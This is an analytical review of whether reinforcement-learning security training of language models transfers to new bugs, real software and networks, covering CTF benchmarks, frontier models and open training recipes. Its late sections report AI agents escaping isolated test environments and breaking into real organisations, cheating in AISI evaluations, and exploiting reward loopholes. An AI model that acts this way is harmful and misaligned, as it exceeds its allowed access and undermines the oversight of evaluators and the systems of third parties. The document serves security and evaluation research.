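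Both projects tested their models on three collections of challenges:

- InterCode-CTF, from picoCTF, a competition site for high-school students (91 usable challenges)
- NYU CTF Bench, from a university competition (192)
- Cybench, from four professional competitions (40)

The published percentages correspond to whole numbers of tasks, so the table gives the number solved out of 323.

| Qwen3 model | Untrained | Trained on CTF-Dojo (486 recordings) | Trained on Cyber-Zero (9,464 recordings) |
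|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 43 | 61 | 75 |
| 14B | 65 | 83 | 94 |
| 32B | 71 | 103 | 108 |

The largest gains are 9.9 points for CTF-Dojo and 11.4 points for Cyber-Zero, both at 32B. These are 2025 models and much stronger ones exist now, so the gains from training are more informative than the final scores. Much of the gain came from the easiest tests. After CTF-Dojo training, the 32B model solved 32 more tasks, of which 16 were high-school challenges, 11 were from the university set and five were from Cybench, where it went from two solved to seven.

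In Cyber-Zero, Zhuo and colleagues trained only on competitions that the benchmarks don't cover. For CTF-Dojo, they removed three challenges that overlapped with the tests. Since each challenge is usually its own small program, the gains are fairly good evidence of transfer to new codebases, but they aren't evidence of transfer to new kinds of task, because all six categories appear in both the training and the test data.

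### Whether execution makes the difference

CTF-Dojo calls training signals from execution "not only effective but pivotal". Cyber-Zero, which trained on simulated recordings, is a good check on that claim because its starting models, scaffold, 40-turn limit, test tasks and main training settings match those of CTF-Dojo. Cyber-Zero produced the better model at every size, although it used about 19 times as many recordings. At 32B, its model solved only five more tasks, which could be noise. Zhuo and colleagues found that the 14B Cyber-Zero model's score on NYU CTF Bench fell from 9.9% to 7.7%, or by about four tasks, when it sampled its answers at random instead of always taking the most likely one.

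A fairer test of execution would use equal numbers of recordings, and one published result comes close. Zhuo and colleagues also trained the 14B model on a tenth of the Cyber-Zero challenges, which should be roughly 950 recordings. It scored 58.2% on InterCode-CTF, slightly below the untrained model's 60.4%. The same model trained on 486 CTF-Dojo recordings scored 71.4%, a 12-task advantage for execution with about half as much data. CTF-Dojo's second teacher probably isn't the reason, since a 14B model trained on recordings from DeepSeek-V3 alone scored 24.8% across all the tests, compared with 25.7% for both teachers.

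Execution therefore seems to make each recording more useful, but training can work without it. The evidence for this added benefit comes from one model size on one benchmark, and very small amounts of either kind of recording had little effect. With 100 CTF-Dojo recordings, the 14B model scored 19.8% overall, no better than the 20.1% it scored before training.

Cyber-Zero also depends indirectly on execution, because its simulated computer relied on written solutions from people who had solved the real challenges. Such solutions exist for old competitions, but not for bugs that nobody has found yet. Without one, a simulated computer could easily report a success that would never happen on a real machine.

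### What the filter selects

The recordings come only from challenges that the teachers could solve, which changes the mix of categories. The table compares the challenges in CTF-Dojo, the ones that at least one teacher solved, and the combined test set.

| Category | Challenges available | Solved by a teacher | Share of solved challenges | Share of test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 228 | 141 | 51% | 26% |
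| Reverse engineering | 123 | 52 | 19% | 26% |
| Miscellaneous | 85 | 36 | 13% | 18% |
| Binary exploitation | 163 | 20 | 7% | 13% |
| Forensics | 38 | 17 | 6% | 10% |
| Web | 21 | 8 | 3% | 7% |

The teachers solved 62% of the cryptography challenges but only 12% of the binary exploitation ones. This filter therefore removed most memory errors from the training data, whereas a crash reward concentrates training on them. The training data included at most 16 recordings of web challenges, the category most likely to contain flaws like the one in `read_invoice`.

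The main results give each trained model one score per benchmark, so they don't show whether the many cryptography challenges in the training set helped with the 24 web tasks. The paper also reports results by category for models that attempted the training challenges without having trained on them, and these suggest that skill in one category doesn't reliably predict skill in another. Without hints, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 13 of the 21 web challenges but only 24 of the 163 binary exploitation challenges. Qwen3-32B solved 23% of the reverse engineering challenges and 22% of the cryptography challenges, but only two in web and three in binary exploitation.

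### Coding agents in a security scaffold

Xiaomi's run did not show how much of its models' security gain came from coding practice. Zhuo and colleagues tested two models that might have helped answer this, the 7B and 32B versions of SWE-agent-LM, which other researchers had trained to fix software bugs. The 7B version solved no security challenges, while a comparable Qwen2.5 model without the bug-fixing practice solved 10.8%. The 32B version solved 12.7%, and the comparable Qwen2.5 model solved 23.2%. Zhuo and colleagues conclude that debugging skills do not transfer to security.

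Coding practice had apparently left the SWE-agent-LM models unable to work in an unfamiliar scaffold, and training on Cyber-Zero apparently repaired that. Before this training, the 7B SWE-agent-LM model failed to follow basic instructions. Afterward, it and the 7B Qwen2.5 model both scored about 17%, while the 32B models scored 26.3% (SWE-agent-LM) and 27.9% (Qwen2.5). The experiment is therefore weak evidence that coding skill is useless for security. It also doesn't support the idea that coding skill helps, because the models with coding practice ended up no better than those without it.

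### Training on cryptography alone

Muzsai and colleagues ran the clearest test of transfer between categories, because they trained only on cryptography. They generated 5,000 puzzles for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which could write and run Python code, and trained it with GRPO. Their main measure, Pass@8, is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in eight attempts. On new cryptography puzzles, the trained models reached 88% to 90%. The paper's results table implies a score of 10% before training, but its introduction gives 35%.

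The researchers trained three versions of the model, one with hints for its puzzles, one without hints, and one with hints for about the first half of training. They then tested the models on 120 picoCTF challenges from all six categories and on 135 multiple-choice questions about cryptography.

| Training | New cryptography puzzles | picoCTF, six categories | Multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|---|
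| With hints | 90% | 18% (+11 points) | 4% (no change) |
| Without hints | 88% | 8% (+1) | 3% (−1) |
| Hints first, then none | 90% | 18% (+11) | 19% (+15) |

The version trained without hints was the most consistent on the cryptography puzzles, solving 24% of them in at least five of eight attempts, compared with 14% for the others, but it improved least on other tasks. As with the answers-only detector of Nie and colleagues, selecting the model that did best on the type of task used in training would have favored one that transferred poorly.

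The picoCTF gain is weaker evidence of improvement in other categories than it seems. Muzsai and colleagues pool the six categories into one score, and 95 of the 120 challenges come with files, such as compiled programs or network recordings, that their agent could not process efficiently. That leaves 25 challenges (21%), and the best models solved about 22. They may have been close to the most their tools allowed, and nearly all the tasks they solved may have been ones that a short Python program can handle. The result is consistent with no improvement in binary exploitation, reverse engineering or forensics.

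The multiple-choice result has a different problem. Each question offers between four and eight answers. If one answer is correct, a model that guesses at random gets at least one of eight attempts right with probability

1 − (3/4)⁸ = 90% with four options

1 − (7/8)⁸ = 66% with eight options.

All the scores in the table are far below this. The models must usually have failed to give an acceptable answer at all, so the 15-point gain probably reflects better handling of the answer format more than better cryptography.

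The training curves support the same interpretation for part of the gain on the puzzles. At first, the model often wrote working code but invented an answer without waiting for the code to run. The share of answers in the correct format rose from about 40% to nearly 80% in the first 50 of 250 training steps, and the share of code that ran without errors rose from 39% to 56%, mostly in the first 30 steps. The rate of correct solutions rose more slowly, from 10% to 30% over the whole run. Learning to run a program and read its output before answering helps with any kind of flaw. A stronger model already does this, so this part of the transfer would probably disappear if training started from one.

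### Reinforcement learning in two stages

In *Pentest-R1*, Kong, Hu and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train an 8B model derived from Qwen3 in two stages. In the first stage, the model predicted the expert's next command in more than 500 published walkthroughs of attacks on practice machines. Its reward depended mainly on how closely its command matched the expert's, and no commands were executed. The second stage rewarded the model for the results of executing its commands on InterCode-CTF, so that benchmark was a training set for this model, not a test. The model earned +1.0 for capturing the flag and +0.1 for each command that ran successfully, and lost 0.1 for each command that failed.

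Those small rewards add up over an eight-turn attempt. Suppose a group of four attempts has the following results, with an average reward of 0.9.

| Attempt | Reward | Credit in the update |
|---|---|---|
| Eight harmless commands, no flag | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| Four commands succeed and four fail, no flag | 0.0 | −0.9 |
| Flag on the second command | 1.1 | +0.2 |
| Flag on the eighth command | 1.7 | +0.8 |

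The update would reinforce the slow solution four times as strongly as the quick one and barely discourage the attempt that did nothing useful. But the trained model used 31% fewer tokens on Cybench than the original model, so the flaw in the reward may have mattered little over such short attempts.

Kong and colleagues tested the resulting agent on Cybench and on AutoPenBench, a set of 33 penetration-testing tasks in which an agent attacks a practice system. The table shows how many tasks each version solved in at least one of three attempts.

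| Training | AutoPenBench (33 tasks) | Cybench (40 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on walkthroughs | 1 | 3 |
| Reinforcement learning on walkthroughs only | 3 | 5 |
| Reinforcement learning on flags only | 3 | 4 |
| Reinforcement learning on both | 8 | 6 |

Training on flag rewards alone raised the number of solved tasks by three across the two benchmarks, which could be luck. For a model already trained on walkthroughs, it raised the number by six, five of them on AutoPenBench. Kong and colleagues interpret this as a synergy between the two training stages. The rise from one task to eight on AutoPenBench is probably real, but the counts are too small to show how much each stage contributed.

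Overlap between the training walkthroughs and Cybench could also have helped. Many of the walkthroughs come from Hack The Box, a training site that also ran one of the four competitions behind Cybench, and Kong and colleagues don't describe checking for shared material. Practice machines differ from competition challenges, so any overlap may be small.

### Training against model size

Good training on the right tasks can raise a model's score about as much as making the model four times as large, at least for 2025 models on tests where most scores are low. On Cybench, Pentest-R1 solved 15% of the tasks, while Qwen3-32B, a model four times as large, solved 5% without special training. Cyber-Zero's trained 8B model solved 75 of 323 tasks, slightly more than the 71 solved by the 32B model without special training, but CTF-Dojo's 8B model solved only 61.

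Training also helps larger models more. Training on the same CTF-Dojo recordings helped models solve 18 more tasks at 8B and 14B, but 32 more at 32B. The gap between Xiaomi's Flash and Pro on exploits also suggests this. None of the studies trains models of several sizes under several rewards, so they can't show whether reward design generally matters more or less than scale.

Comparisons with commercial models are even less reliable. Pentest-R1 tied with Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 15% on Cybench in tests by Kong and colleagues, but the same Claude model solved 30% in tests by Zhuo and colleagues, who used a different scaffold and allowed 40 turns per task instead of 15.

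### Known vulnerabilities in real software

Pentest-R1's result on AutoPenBench comes closest to testing whether competition training carries over to real software. According to He and colleagues, 22 of the benchmark's tasks are artificial and 11 use real, publicly catalogued vulnerabilities. Kong and colleagues report only that their model solved eight tasks in total, so all eight could be artificial.

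He and colleagues also list xOffense, a 2025 system that fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on penetration-testing data and scored 72.72% on the same benchmark. If that figure is the share of tasks completed, xOffense completed 24 of 33, including at least two of the real vulnerabilities. But it coordinates several agents and was trained on penetration tests, so we can't tell from its score how much practice on capture-the-flag challenges contributes.

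As with old OSS-Fuzz bugs, models may remember published solutions to competition challenges and catalogued vulnerabilities. He et al. cite CTFusion, a 2026 benchmark that detected 71 cases of memorization. Removing them lowered success by 29%. Comparing a model with its version from before the security training reduces this problem, because both have seen the same solutions, but training on flags could still make a model more likely to submit an answer it remembers. A fair test on real software would therefore need vulnerabilities disclosed after the starting model's knowledge cutoff. It would also need a separate score for each kind of flaw.

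## Frontier models on real software and networks

Carlini and colleagues tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, mainly by having it search current software for unknown bugs. They did this partly because a model can't remember a vulnerability that nobody has found yet, and partly because the model had come close to the maximum score on most of their benchmarks, which could no longer show much progress. However, success on real software doesn't reveal which training produced it, because the companies that build the strongest models disclose little about their training.

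### Two explanations of Mythos Preview's skill

Claude Opus 4.6, the predecessor of Mythos Preview, was good at finding bugs and poor at exploiting them. Carlini and colleagues had both models try to exploit bugs that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview 181 times. Another test covered about 7,000 entry points into roughly a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash on five levels, from a plain crash to complete control of the program. Opus 4.6 reached the first level between 150 and 175 times, the second about 100 times and the third once. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes at the first two levels and a handful at the next two, and it took complete control of ten fully patched targets.

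Carlini and colleagues see this skill as a by-product of general improvements. They write that they "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities" and that the same improvements made it better at repairing vulnerabilities.

A rival explanation, inferred from outside Anthropic, is that the skill more likely came from reinforcement learning aimed at attacks. Attacks suit this training very well because software to practise on is plentiful and checking an attack is much easier than devising one. Anthropic already had the scaffolds and isolated machines from its work on coding agents, and it could have turned its security evaluations into training tasks. The explanation also fits the pattern of gains, since Mythos Preview improved enormously in security, substantially in software engineering and less in most other areas. On this view, making a model larger brings broad,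 fairly modest gains, while a sudden jump in one ability usually comes from training on that ability.

Anthropic's statement doesn't fully rule out the rival explanation. The company denies setting out to produce these abilities, but some training tasks could still have rewarded the model for triggering or fixing bugs, and Anthropic doesn't disclose the mix of tasks.

A sudden jump in successful exploits is also weaker evidence of special training than it looks, because gains in reliability at each step multiply over a long exploit, as in the comparison of Xiaomi's two models. If an exploit takes ten equally hard steps, a model that succeeds 1% of the time gets each step right 63% of the time, and one that succeeds 72% of the time gets each step right 97% of the time. (The 72% assumes that the 181 successes came from the 250 attempts Anthropic describes elsewhere.) The failure rate per step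 would have fallen from 37% to 3%, which is less dramatic than going from two successes to 181 but still a large improvement that needs an explanation.

In the system card for Mythos Preview, the safety report released with its announcement, Anthropic says its index of general capability rose faster than before with this model, although the size of the acceleration depended heavily on the method. Anthropic attributes the acceleration to specific advances by its human researchers and keeps the details confidential. This supports the by-product account, unless the advances were themselves new ways of training on checkable tasks.

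The other evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, estimates how quickly the length of the tasks that models can complete was growing. On software tasks, the length had doubled every 4.2 months, or every 4.0 months with Mythos Preview included. On security tasks, it had doubled every 4.7 months, but Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were both far above that trend. A model that is slightly ahead in software and far ahead in security looks more like the product of targeted training. But the security estimate relies on only six tasks of eight hours or more, and both models solved nearly all of them, so AISI can't say how far above the trend they were.

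Neither explanation of Mythos Preview's skill makes the model good evidence of transfer. If the skill came from general training, it isn't evidence of how far security training generalizes. If Anthropic trained the model on exploits, its success at exploits is success at the trained task. The model would be good evidence if its security training had rewarded only crashes and it had also improved at exploits or logic bugs. Anthropic has published no comparison with a copy of the model trained without security tasks.

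### The model OpenAI trained to find vulnerabilities

OpenAI has said more about one of its own models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* (2026) describes the model as "the first we've directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities". It doesn't say whether the training signal came from execution, from labels or from human judgement, or how much of this training there was. OpenAI published scores for the new model and its predecessor, in percent:

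| Benchmark | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag challenges | 67.4 | 77.6 | 10.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 64.0 | 77.3 | 13.3 |
| OSWorld-Verified (office tasks on a desktop computer) | 38.2 | 64.7 | 26.5 |
| SWE-Lancer IC Diamond (freelance programming jobs) | 76.0 | 81.4 | 5.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 56.4 | 56.8 | 0.4 |

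The gain on security challenges is smaller than the gain on command-line tasks, which need many of the same habits. Any extra advantage from training directly on vulnerabilities doesn't show up here, though it might in a test of finding bugs in large codebases, which capture-the-flag challenges mostly don't measure. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could carry out a complete attack on its own, but as a precaution it released the model under its strictest security safeguards to date.

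Comparing companies gives a similar impression. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* treats GPT-5.3-Codex and Opus 4.6, both from February 2026, as about equally good at short security tasks. OpenAI trained its model directly to find vulnerabilities, but Anthropic hasn't said whether it did the same with Opus 4.6. If it didn't, the training gave OpenAI's model no visible lead. Otherwise, the comparison can't show whether such training helps.

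### Finding bugs and exploiting them

In June 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It assessed finding vulnerabilities separately from exploiting them and reached a different conclusion on each.

For exploits, the review combines about 15 benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: three to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (one to five). Most of the lead came from a few tests that are still hard, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Anthropic's researchers draw the same distinction in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), writing that they were most concerned by the model's ability to turn bugs into building blocks for attacks and combine those into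 complete attacks.

The Firefox result is less broad than the count of 181 suggests. The test allowed five attempts at each of 50 groups of crashes, without the browser's sandbox and several other defences. Anthropic reports in the system card that almost every successful attempt used the same two bugs, whichever crash it started from. Across the tests, Mythos Preview exploited four different bugs and Opus 4.6 exploited one. Mythos Preview was much more reliable on a few promising bugs and somewhat better at exploiting a wider range of bugs. The task included recognizing which bugs were promising, a skill that a model doesn't practise when it is rewarded for reproducing a bug named in its instructions.

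Epoch AI counted publicly recorded serious vulnerabilities at 21 organisations and found 142% more than the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% more in May. Shortly before, Anthropic had launched Project Glasswing, which gave a group of companies access to Mythos Preview to secure their own software, along with up to $100 million in credits for using it. Carlini and colleagues spent less than $20,000 on a thousand searches of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and found several dozen bugs. At that price, $100 million would pay for 5,000 such projects. Heavy spending on an older model might have produced much of the same rise, but nobody has published that comparison.

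The maintainers of curl, a widely used library for transferring data, reported a rare disappointing result. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more than the AI tools the project had already used. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at discovery. Another possibility is that curl had few bugs left, in which case no tool could have found many. Epoch AI also reports a claim by the security company AISLE that some small open models can recognize several of the bugs Anthropic had showcased. Recognizing a bug in code that someone has already picked out is much easier than finding the bug in the first place.

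According to the review, Mythos Preview's clearest advantage in finding bugs is that more of its reports are worth reading. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare noticed few false alarms, and both Cloudflare and the security company Palo Alto Networks found that the model could combine minor bugs into serious attacks. Reproduction training might teach an agent to report a bug in every program, because every program it has seen had one. The model is less prone to this because writing a working exploit is a good way to check that a bug is real. The instructions in Anthropic's scaffold also help, because they let the agent answer that it found no bug, and another copy of the model reviews each report.

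Organisations rarely publish failed searches, so readers usually can't tell how many attempts an announced exploit took. Carlini and colleagues do report some failures. After several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, Mythos Preview had found many bugs that an attacker could trigger remotely, but the kernel's layered defences kept it from turning any of them into a remote attack. It did write several exploits for attackers who already had an account on the machine. It also found a memory error in software that separates cloud customers from one another, but failed to exploit it. An outside tester reported that an early version found no new way out of a correctly configured, up-to-date sandbox.

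These failures came after the bug had been found, when the model had to get past a defence. A reward for causing crashes gives no practice at that. But Mythos Preview got past defences in other cases, so the failures don't show that its training lacked such practice.

### Logic bugs in real software

Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos Preview can reliably distinguish what code is meant to do from what it actually does. For example, it can identify that a login function is meant to admit only authorized users, even if the code lets others through.

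Besides login bypasses, the reported flaws include some that let outsiders make themselves administrators and others that would let an attacker delete data remotely. The model also found mistakes in widely used cryptography libraries that could let someone forge certificates or read encrypted messages. Like the shared primes in the RSA puzzles, such mistakes needn't cause a crash. These findings are the best examples so far of a model finding bugs like the one in `read_invoice` in software people depend on.

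They remain examples, because Anthropic gives no count of logic bugs, no success rate and no comparison with Opus 4.6. Its accuracy figures also come mostly from memory errors. All 112 bugs that Opus 4.6 reported in Firefox were real, but a sanitizer had confirmed them, and sanitizers can't confirm logic bugs. Professional reviewers agreed exactly with Mythos Preview's severity rating on 89% of 198 reports, but the published figures don't separate logic bugs from memory errors. Most of the bugs were also still unpatched when the post appeared, so outsiders couldn't check them. Anthropic published digital fingerprints of some reports so that it can later prove it had them in April.

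Epoch AI's index includes some benchmarks on flaws that needn't cause a crash. Two of them, CVE-Bench and a private one from the security company XBOW, test attacks on web applications, but their overall success rates don't separate logic bugs from other web flaws. A third is Anthropic's set of 405 smart contracts that real attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. The index gives Mythos Preview 100% on this set, based on Anthropic's statement that the model exploited every vulnerability tested. The score is impressive, but accounts of those attacks may have been in the model's training data, and smart contracts are much smaller than an operating system or an online store.

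Mozilla, which makes Firefox, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers but said it found no entirely new classes of vulnerability. This would be expected if the model already knew the documented classes and became better at matching code against them. Mozilla's observation doesn't help determine whether training on one known class helps a model find another.

Carlini and colleagues see web flaws such as cross-site scripting as close relatives of memory corruption, because in both cases an attacker's data ends up running as code. If they are right, a model trained on memory errors would have to generalize less to succeed on cross-site scripting than on missing permission checks, even though cross-site scripting affects websites rather than C programs. A future experiment that held out "web bugs" as a single group would mix these easier and harder cases.

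OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.3-Codex also gives a hint that models can find bugs outside memory-unsafe code without being directly trained to. In it, OpenAI mentioned that a researcher had used Codex, its coding agent, to find vulnerabilities in Next.js, a framework for building websites. The vulnerabilities became public a week before the announcement, so the researcher probably used an older model, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first that OpenAI had directly trained to find vulnerabilities. But the researcher directed the search, and OpenAI didn't say how much of it the model did.

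### Attacks on simulated company networks

Attacking a network takes many steps on many machines, and most of those steps don't involve crashing anything. For the test in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, researchers built The Last Ones, a simulated company network with a planned 32-step attack from first exploration to full takeover. They estimate a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The agent starts with access to the network and may use up to 100 million tokens.

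In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the simulation, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. In May, AISI published results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for GPT-5.5. The table shows complete successes, including those on Cooling Tower, a second simulation based on industrial equipment.

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
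|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

With ten attempts each, the differences are uncertain. The 95% interval is about 11% to 60% for three successes in ten and about 31% to 83% for six in ten. The newer version's improvement on The Last Ones could be luck, but its success on Cooling Tower makes a real gain more likely.

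That gain is the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison of Mythos Preview's training. Epoch AI also distinguishes an early version, which was about level with GPT-5.5, from a much stronger one that Anthropic gave to its partners on 7 April. Something in the later stages of development probably improved the model's security skill. This is consistent with reinforcement learning having contributed a lot, but equally consistent with the later training having consisted of coding and general agent tasks. Anthropic hasn't said what changed between the versions.

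The networks in these tests were easy targets in some respects, because they contained deliberate weaknesses, nobody defended them, and the agent faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The early version's failure on Cooling Tower is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary computer network that came before them.

By December 2026, AISI had results from a much harder simulation, Zero Energy, which it built with the US security company SpecterOps. The network belongs to a fictional research company and has separate corporate, management and research sections, modern login controls and automated protection on its machines. The builders did not plant a route through it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models took control of the research section in every completed attempt,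 while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, whose one other attempt ended early because of an unrelated fault.

How the agents succeeded is as relevant to transfer as their score. AISI's technical report, as quoted in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), describes agents that formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments, combined what they had learned on different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. Earlier simulations had not produced this behaviour. It resembles work common to every bug class, such as inferring hidden conditions and correcting a plan after a failure, and the agents did it without crash reports or milestones to show their progress. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical attempt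 took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

But the test doesn't show that the skill transferred from a different kind of training. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI tests its models on 15 simulated networks of its own, and it's unclear whether OpenAI also trains them on similar networks. If it does, Zero Energy was a new network within a familiar kind of task. That would still be a harder test than the one Normann and colleagues used, which had new practice machines from trained families, because nobody had deliberately planted the weaknesses in Zero Energy's network.

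A misconfigured router also helped the models by letting them reach internal services that they should have been able to reach only after breaking into other machines. Researchers had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' built-in protections, no security team was watching, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the design, cautioned that the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. The Centre also noted that many real company networks may be less secure than the simulated one.

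Agents don't always succeed in simulations in the intended way. AISI announced in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its security evaluations. An agent that finds a shortcut left by the simulation's builders may show ingenuity, but the shortcut wouldn't exist in a company's network.

### When test agents reached live systems

In 2026, several agents attacked real organisations during security tests, although nobody had intended them to. These incidents provide evidence about transfer because the agents used skills from their test environments on systems that nobody had prepared for them.

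One took place in July, when OpenAI agents in a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. The breach shows that these models could get past the defences of a working technology company, but because several were involved, it is poor evidence of what one agent can do alone.

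In the same post, published on 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organisations. A later review brought the total to four incidents, all in evaluations built by the same outside partner. The agents had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, so they presumably treated the real systems as they would a test. In August, AISI also reported an incident. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that researchers had given agents internet access so they would have a real attacker's tools, and that in a small number of runs the agents used it against real systems.

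The incidents are good evidence that some skills carry over from tests to live targets, but poor evidence of how often, because an incident is discovered mainly when an agent gets in. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as serious as the four. An agent that tried a real system and failed would probably have counted as less serious, so the four cases don't show how many attempts failed. The organisations were also not a random sample of targets, and some may have had weaker defences than the simulated networks.

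These incidents also don't show how much of the models' skill came from security training. The models had received general training, coding practice and unknown amounts of security training, and no version without the security training was used on the same systems. To measure its contribution, researchers would have to run versions of the same model with and without it on a fixed set of real programs, with the owners' permission, and publish every attempt, including those that found nothing.

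## What transfer means for the spread of offensive capability through open recipes

Outsiders can't repeat the training of the strongest closed models, but several of the smaller experiments have open recipes, with published training tasks, oracles, code or weights that anyone can apply to another model. Whether these recipes mostly help people who repair software or people who attack it depends on how far the trained skill transfers and how cheaply others can extend the training.

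### What the recipes contain and cost

Xiaomi published a 9-billion-parameter model, about 1,000 vulnerability-reproduction tasks with the rules that check them, about 6,000 tasks from other fields, and the training software. The model is a starting point, so users who want the gain from security rewards have to run the reinforcement learning themselves. Xiaomi doesn't say what that stage cost for the small model, but it put the cost for its large models at $2.6 million for Pro and $0.9 million for Flash.

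Security tasks made up 4% of that training. If cost were proportional to the number of tasks, security training would have cost about $104,000 for Pro and $36,000 for Flash. But 12.7% of Pro's cost went to a model that graded attempts, mainly at coding tasks, while the security tasks were graded by a simple text match. Leaving out the cost of the grading model lowers the estimate for Pro to about $91,000.

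The length of the attempts matters more. Across 25 sources of training tasks, the average amount of text per attempt varied by a factor of 90. If a security attempt cost twice as much as the average attempt in the other fields, the security share of Pro's remaining $2.27 million would be

(0.04 × 2) / (0.04 × 2 + 0.96) = 7.7%, or about $175,000.

If it cost half as much, the share would be about $46,000. A small company could afford any of these sums, but they cover only extra training on a model that Xiaomi had already pretrained on about 30 trillion tokens. Nobody knows whether the same security tasks would have worked as well without the accompanying coding tasks.

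The Linux model was far cheaper. Normann and colleagues ran its reinforcement learning in about 11.5 hours on four Nvidia H100 data-centre chips, and estimated that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together cost $121. That estimate covers only the final version, not their earlier comparisons of six kinds of demonstration and four rewards. Anyone who repeats the recipe can skip those comparisons because the results are public, along with the code, data and model. The finished model takes up about 8 gigabytes and runs on one consumer graphics card.

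Yang and colleagues used much more hardware for OpenAegis, fine-tuning it on 256 graphics chips. They don't say for how long, but one day would come to 6,144 chip-hours, over 130 times the 46 used for the Linux model's reinforcement learning. They released the training tasks and the method for building them, and they say they also released the model.

A recipe also saves labour that these sums don't include. Xiaomi had a separate agent look for ways to earn reward without doing the task, such as finding a leftover copy of the solution. The agent found many loopholes Xiaomi had missed during earlier training, and Xiaomi repaired the tasks and reran the agent until it found none. If the published tasks went through the same screening, people who download them don't have to repeat that work.

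Developers can also buy tasks. In May 2026, Bugcrowd offered hundreds of thousands of training environments built from open-source vulnerabilities, according to SecurityBrief's *Bugcrowd launches RL environments for AI security training* (2026). They cover finding, exploiting and repairing bugs, and the company says that providers of large language models already use them. If the company's claims are roughly right, Xiaomi's 1,000 open tasks are a small fraction of what a paying developer can get, and withholding open tasks would mostly restrict people who can't pay, including universities, small security firms and less wealthy criminals.

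### Where the balance tips towards attackers

Attackers and defenders can use the same skill but don't gain equally from it. The table covers the six distances and splits the distance to new tasks into discovery and exploit development, because these two have different effects.

| If the skill transfers to | A defender can | An attacker can |
|---|---|---|
| New bugs of a trained class | Check that a fix works | Crash systems that lack the fix |
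| New codebases | Do the same for software of any kind, including private code | Do the same for any program whose source is public |
| New bug classes | Find missing permission checks before release | Use them, often without any further step |
| New tasks: discovery | Repair bugs before anyone else finds them | Find bugs that nobody has repaired |
| New tasks: exploit development | Prove that a bug is serious | Take control of the program |
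| Real targets | Test their own network | Break into someone else's |
| Offensive skill in general | Run a full security test without specialists | Run a full attack without specialists |

If the skill stays within the first two rows, a recipe mostly produces crash finders, which need the program's source code and a sanitizer build. The owner of a private program has both and can fix the bugs found, while an outsider usually has neither. The owner's advantage is smaller for open-source software, because attackers can read the code too.

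Reproducing bugs also has offensive uses. An attacker is in nearly the same position as the agent in training on the day after developers publish a fix, when the flaw is public and many users haven't installed the new version. Those users are protected because a crash is usually only a nuisance, and the attacker still has to turn it into control of the system.

A hypothetical example shows how much that protection matters. Suppose the share of users without the fix halves every ten days, and a skilled attacker needs 30 days to build a working exploit. By then, 12.5% of users are still exposed. If a trained agent cuts the 30 days to five, 71% are exposed. To get back to 12.5%, users would have to install fixes six times as fast, halving the unprotected share every 1.7 days. Help with finding bugs doesn't have this effect, since a defender who finds the bug first can prepare the fix before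 the bug becomes public.

For memory errors, the balance changes within the fourth distance, between discovery and exploit development. For logic bugs it can change earlier. An agent that triggers the flaw in `read_invoice` already has another customer's invoice, so it doesn't need to build an exploit. If crash training carried over to missing permission checks, attackers could use that skill against websites immediately. Website owners would still have the advantage of seeing their own code, which outsiders can only probe through requests.

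The evidence on training with execution rewards supports transfer to new bugs and, less firmly, to new codebases, but the effect of this training on exploit development is unknown. On that evidence, a recipe for reproducing memory errors is mostly defensive.

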